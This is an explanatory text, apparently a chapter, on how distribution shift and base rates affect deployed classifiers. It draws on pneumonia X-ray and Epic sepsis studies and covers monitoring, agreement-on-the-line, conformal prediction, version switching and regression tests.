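A change in the inputs, called covariate shift, alters P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each answer for a given input. The growth in home claims is one example, and retinal photographs from an unfamiliar camera may be another. A change in base rates, called label shift, alters P(*y*) but not P(*x* | *y*). If a fraud gang moves to a rival insurer, fraud becomes rarer, but the remaining fraudulent claims may look the same as before.

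Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the link between input and answer. Suppose the police stop writing reports for small thefts. A missing report, once a warning sign, would then mean little, so an identical claim should get a different answer.

New inputs without labels can reveal many changes of the first two kinds, but they may not reveal a change in the link alone. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs keep the same distribution while random errors corrupt the labels. If one in five yes/no labels flips, the accuracy of a classifier that was right 90% of the time falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), even though its inputs and outputs look exactly as they did before.

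### How the base rate changes the meaning of a positive result

Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). If half of 1,000 people are ill, the test gives 450 correct positives and 50 false ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 2% are ill, it gives 18 correct positives among the 20 ill people and 98 false ones among the 980 healthy people. A positive result is then right 18/116, or 15.5%, of the time, although the test's accuracy is 90% in both groups.

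If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the base rate, then

share of positive results that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The same arithmetic can correct a model's probabilities. Suppose a model trained on patients, half of whom were ill, gives a new patient a 90% chance of being ill, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 2/98 gives odds of 0.184, which is a probability of 15.5%.

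A clinic can estimate its base rate, *p*, without labels. The share of positive results, *q*, equals *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), where *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. For this test, that rearranges to *p* = (*q* − 0.1) / 0.8, so 11.6% positives gives an estimate of 2%. But this assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If specificity has fallen to 88%, the test gives 13.6% positives and the formula returns 4.5%, more than twice the true rate.

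### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

A difference in base rates can also give a model a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test sets, and the Indiana images were used only for testing.

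Each network was evaluated by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
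| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.733 on one and 0.805 on the other. Of Mount Sinai's images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. Ranking the images only by source, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of NIH's, gave an AUC of 0.861.

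The networks could easily have used this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital system an image came from, it was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify its source.

They then tested the shortcut by choosing 10,000 patients from each system and changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients in each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. Since the overall rate was the same, this is strong evidence that the imbalance raised the score on the two systems without making the network better at finding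 pneumonia elsewhere.

The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain because its data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That score was still the highest of the three in Indiana, so training on both systems may have helped. The labels also differed, since the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

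### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, the health-software company Epic Systems released a model that scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In the 2021 paper *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

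Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At an alert threshold of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The gap came largely from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the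 clinically meaningful one. Epic's test could therefore have been accurate and still have given a hospital little evidence about whether the model's warnings would be useful.

The model's performance varied between hospitals in later tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

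Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how this version is trained on each hospital's own records, instead of using the same coefficients everywhere, and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the health systems, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

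| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Most alerts were still false, and no single threshold suited every hospital. A threshold of 37 would have missed more than 40% of the cases at Michigan.

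The comparison may slightly favour the new version because its alerts were live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no jump in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

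Few hospitals have published their own tests of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget reports that a systematic review of these tools, covering January 2018 to August 2025, included 22 external studies from 34 sites.

### Models that get worse with age

A saved model's parameters don't change, so its performance can drop only if something else changes. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on test images from the collection it was trained on, which covered February 2020 to February 2021. It scored 0.67 on a second collection, from the same institution, that ran until January 2022.

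The two periods overlap by almost a year, so age may not explain the whole drop. To separate the effect of age from other differences, a developer could score the same model month by month and also run it on the original test set each time. If the test-set score changes, the cause is the software or preprocessing, because the parameters and test images are the same.

A language model goes out of date as facts change after its training cutoff, or earlier if its training text contained old copies of documents. Suppose a model answers 95% of a company's questions correctly at first, and 1% of the answers change each month. After two years, 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or 79%, of the original answers are still current, so the model is right about 75% of the time without a search tool. Accuracy will fall much faster for questions about prices than for questions about the dates of battles. A company can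 measure the decline by writing questions whose answers changed in known months, then comparing the model's accuracy on changes before and after the cutoff.

### Accepting a model for use

The insurer should start by writing down which claims the model is for, including the countries, the policy types and how the claims arrive. It should also define what counts as a correct answer. In the sepsis case, a hospital could have asked Epic whether "sepsis" meant a billing code or a clinical diagnosis, and whether the reported accuracy included scores from after treatment had begun.

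The test data should come from the insurer's own customers and from a later period than the training data. A random split of old records doesn't test the effect of time, and it can put claims from the same customer in both the training and test data. If the data come from several branches, the insurer should score each branch separately, since a combined score can hide the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

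Measuring how well a classifier detects a rare outcome takes a large test set. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a random 1,000 will contain only about 20 frauds. If the classifier catches 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be from 68% to 99%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 86% to 94%, but finding 200 frauds would take around 10,000 randomly chosen claims.

Stress tests should target shortcuts the model might use. A hospital could cover the corner of each X-ray where the metal token appears and see whether the scores change. Covering the corner wouldn't remove the shortcut in the pneumonia images, because many other regions also identified the hospital. A broader check is to train a second model to predict each input's source. If the second model succeeds and the base rates differ between sources, the first model could be relying on the source.

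The insurer also needs an abstention rule to set when the program should give no answer and who handles the case instead. Under Epic's guidance for its second sepsis model, for example, hospitals should disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis in that first hour without a blood count, so the model could not warn about them. Such a rule can be sensible, but the hospital must have another way to find those patients.

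Before anyone acts on the model, the insurer should run it silently beside the existing process. Staff handle claims as usual, while the program records what it would have done. Comparing the two shows what the model would add, which can't be learned from its accuracy alone. In the 2018–2019 Michigan data, the sepsis model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The silent period also provides labels unaffected by the model's alerts.

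After launch, the insurer should keep checking a random sample of claims. Suppose it investigates 100 a month and expects 90% accuracy. If it raises an alarm at 18 or more errors, about 1% of months will bring a false alarm. A fall to 80% accuracy would trigger the alarm in 73% of months, but a fall to 85% would trigger it in only 24%, so detecting small declines takes larger samples or several months of data. Tracking missing fields, the share of positive results and disagreement between models can give earlier warnings. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes model disagreement as a common monitoring tool.

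### Estimating accuracy without new labels

An investigation may take months, so an insurer would like to estimate accuracy from the new claims alone. Theory gives only loose limits. In one standard result, accuracy in training and in use can't differ by more than the distance between the training and new distributions. If 30% of new claims are of a kind that never appeared in training and the rest are unchanged, that distance is 0.3, so with a held-out accuracy of 90%, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Other limits include a term, λ, for how the labels in training relate to those in use. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that developers generally can't estimate λ without labels from the new source.

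In real models, accuracy on shifted data is often closely related to held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. The points often fell close to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the matching point on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). They called this linear pattern accuracy-on-the-line. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models.

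Where the line holds, the model with the better held-out accuracy is likely to be better on the new data too. Predicting how accurate it will be requires enough labelled new data to find the line's slope and height. The line doesn't always hold. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% there. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship. A model can fit wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, and this may do little harm until those features change.

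Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without new labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on held-out data and then on shifted data. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates usually lay on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore:

1. Run several neural networks on held-out data and on the new, unlabelled data.
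2. Calculate each pair's agreement rate on both sets and apply the probit transform.
3. Fit a line through these points.
4. Use that line to convert each network's held-out accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images like those in CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 90% held-out accuracy has a transformed value of 1.28, and 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 is about 0.89, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, the average error was two percentage points or less.

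If the agreement rates don't form a clear line, that is a useful warning that held-out accuracy may be a poor guide. Both were true on the tissue samples. But researchers have only observed the match between the two lines and can't guarantee it, and Baek and colleagues found it only for neural networks. It fails when the link between inputs and labels changes but the inputs don't. In the example with one label in five flipped, the networks agree exactly as often as before, so the method still estimates 90% when the true accuracy is 74%.

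Later tests had mixed results. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models, including language models that answer questions. For image models, one version's average relative error was about 2% on CIFAR-10.1 but 15% on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, even after the researchers removed cases with weak agreement lines. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance without new labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificial damage, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different group of people. Most users face natural changes, so a good result on blurred photographs is weak evidence that such an estimate will be reliable in a hospital.

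Differences in how common each class is can also make it harder to choose a model for new inputs. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways to choose a model for blood-cell images from a new source. With equal numbers of each cell type, choosing the model that agreed most with the others came within 0.051 of the best model's score, while choosing by accuracy on the original data came within 0.235. The study did not test the agreement method with unequal numbers. Another method, which favours models that spread their answers widely over the cell types, consistently failed when some types became much more common than others.

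### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a simple version, the insurer sets aside 99 labelled claims and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the program keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.3 for each new claim.

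A claim with an 85% chance of fraud gets the set {fraud}. One with a 60% chance gets {fraud, honest}, which the insurer could treat as an abstention. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, though a poor model will produce many sets that contain every answer.

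The 90% is an average over all claims and needn't hold for fraudulent ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a program that always returns {honest} is right 98% of the time but never finds a fraud. The insurer can set a separate threshold for each answer, using labelled claims for which that answer is correct.

The guarantee also assumes that old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. A new type of claim or a new link between claims and fraud breaks this assumption, and the program gives no warning. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses some data from the new source to train an audit model, which estimates how likely the old model is to be right. This can be easier than retraining the old model. For example, if a constant share of labels has become wrong, the audit model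 may only have to learn one number. If nothing has changed, keeping the old model avoids the risk of making it worse by retraining it on a few cases.

### Replacing one version with another

When monitoring shows that a model has got worse, or a better one becomes available, the owner has to decide whether to switch. Suppose a new version raises accuracy on 10,000 test inputs from 92% to 93%. It corrects 500 of the old version's 800 errors but makes 400 new ones.

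| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,800 | 400 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 300 |

McNemar's test checks whether such an improvement could be luck. Like the earlier comparison of two equally good classifiers, it treats the inputs on which exactly one version is right as coin tosses. Of these 900, the new version would win about 450 by luck, with a standard deviation of 15, but it won 500. The usual form of the test statistic is

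(500 − 400)<sup>2</sup> / (500 + 400) = 11.1

If the versions were equally accurate, a result at least this extreme would happen about once in 1,100 tests. The improvement is probably real, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs, 50 corrections and 40 new errors, the statistic would be only 1.1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 29% of the time. The test assumes independent inputs, so 10,000 questions from 50 customers would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

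Users are likely to notice the 400 new errors more than the 500 corrections. The old version was right on 9,200 inputs, and the new one fails on 4.3% of those. If someone has 20 regular tasks that worked before, and each has an independent 4.3% chance of failing, there is a 59% chance that at least one stops working. People who ran into the old errors may have found workarounds or stopped asking those questions, so they gain less from the corrections.

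The errors may also differ in cost. If each correction saves £50 and each new error costs £80, the switch loses £7,000 over the 10,000 inputs even though accuracy rises. Before switching, someone should read a sample of the corrections and the new errors, and check whether the new errors fall mainly on one kind of customer.

The alert threshold may also need to change when a model is replaced. The 2021 study of Epic's first sepsis model used a threshold of 6, while the second version needed a threshold of 14 at the same university to catch 60% of cases. Keeping the old threshold after replacing the model would have changed how many alerts hospital staff received. The four health systems in the 2026 study kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after the switch, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

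### Pinned versions and regression tests

A company that uses a commercial language model may not control when the model is replaced. Some providers offer a general name that points to their latest model and a dated name that points to one fixed version. Using the dated name, which is called pinning the version, prevents the provider from changing the model without the company's knowledge. But the provider can still retire that version, and then the company has to switch to another by the shutdown date. A company that has downloaded a model's parameters can keep running it, as long as it also keeps compatible software.

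If a provider gives three months' notice that it will shut down a model, a company using that model should first run its own questions through the old version and save the answers while it still can. It should record the prompts and settings, and ask each question several times because sampling can vary the answers. It can then run the same questions through the new version. A prompt refined over months for the old version may work poorly with the new one, so the company should also try a revised prompt, then compare the two versions on questions it didn't use to revise the prompt.

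A regression test is a fixed set of inputs with required results that a developer runs before every change. For a customer-service chatbot, one test might check that it never promises a refund outside the company's policy, and another might check that it returns an order number in the format the billing software expects. A program can check the format, but a person may need to judge whether the wording of a reply promises a refund.

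Requiring a new version to pass every test may be unrealistic. If the old version passes 200 tests and the new one has an independent 4.3% chance of failing each, the new one will fail about nine on average, and its chance of passing all 200 is roughly one in 7,000. The company could sort the tests by how much harm a failure would do, so that a false refund promise would block the switch but a clumsy greeting wouldn't. It could then send a small share of customers to the new version first, and switch them back to the old one if serious errors appear before the shutdown date.
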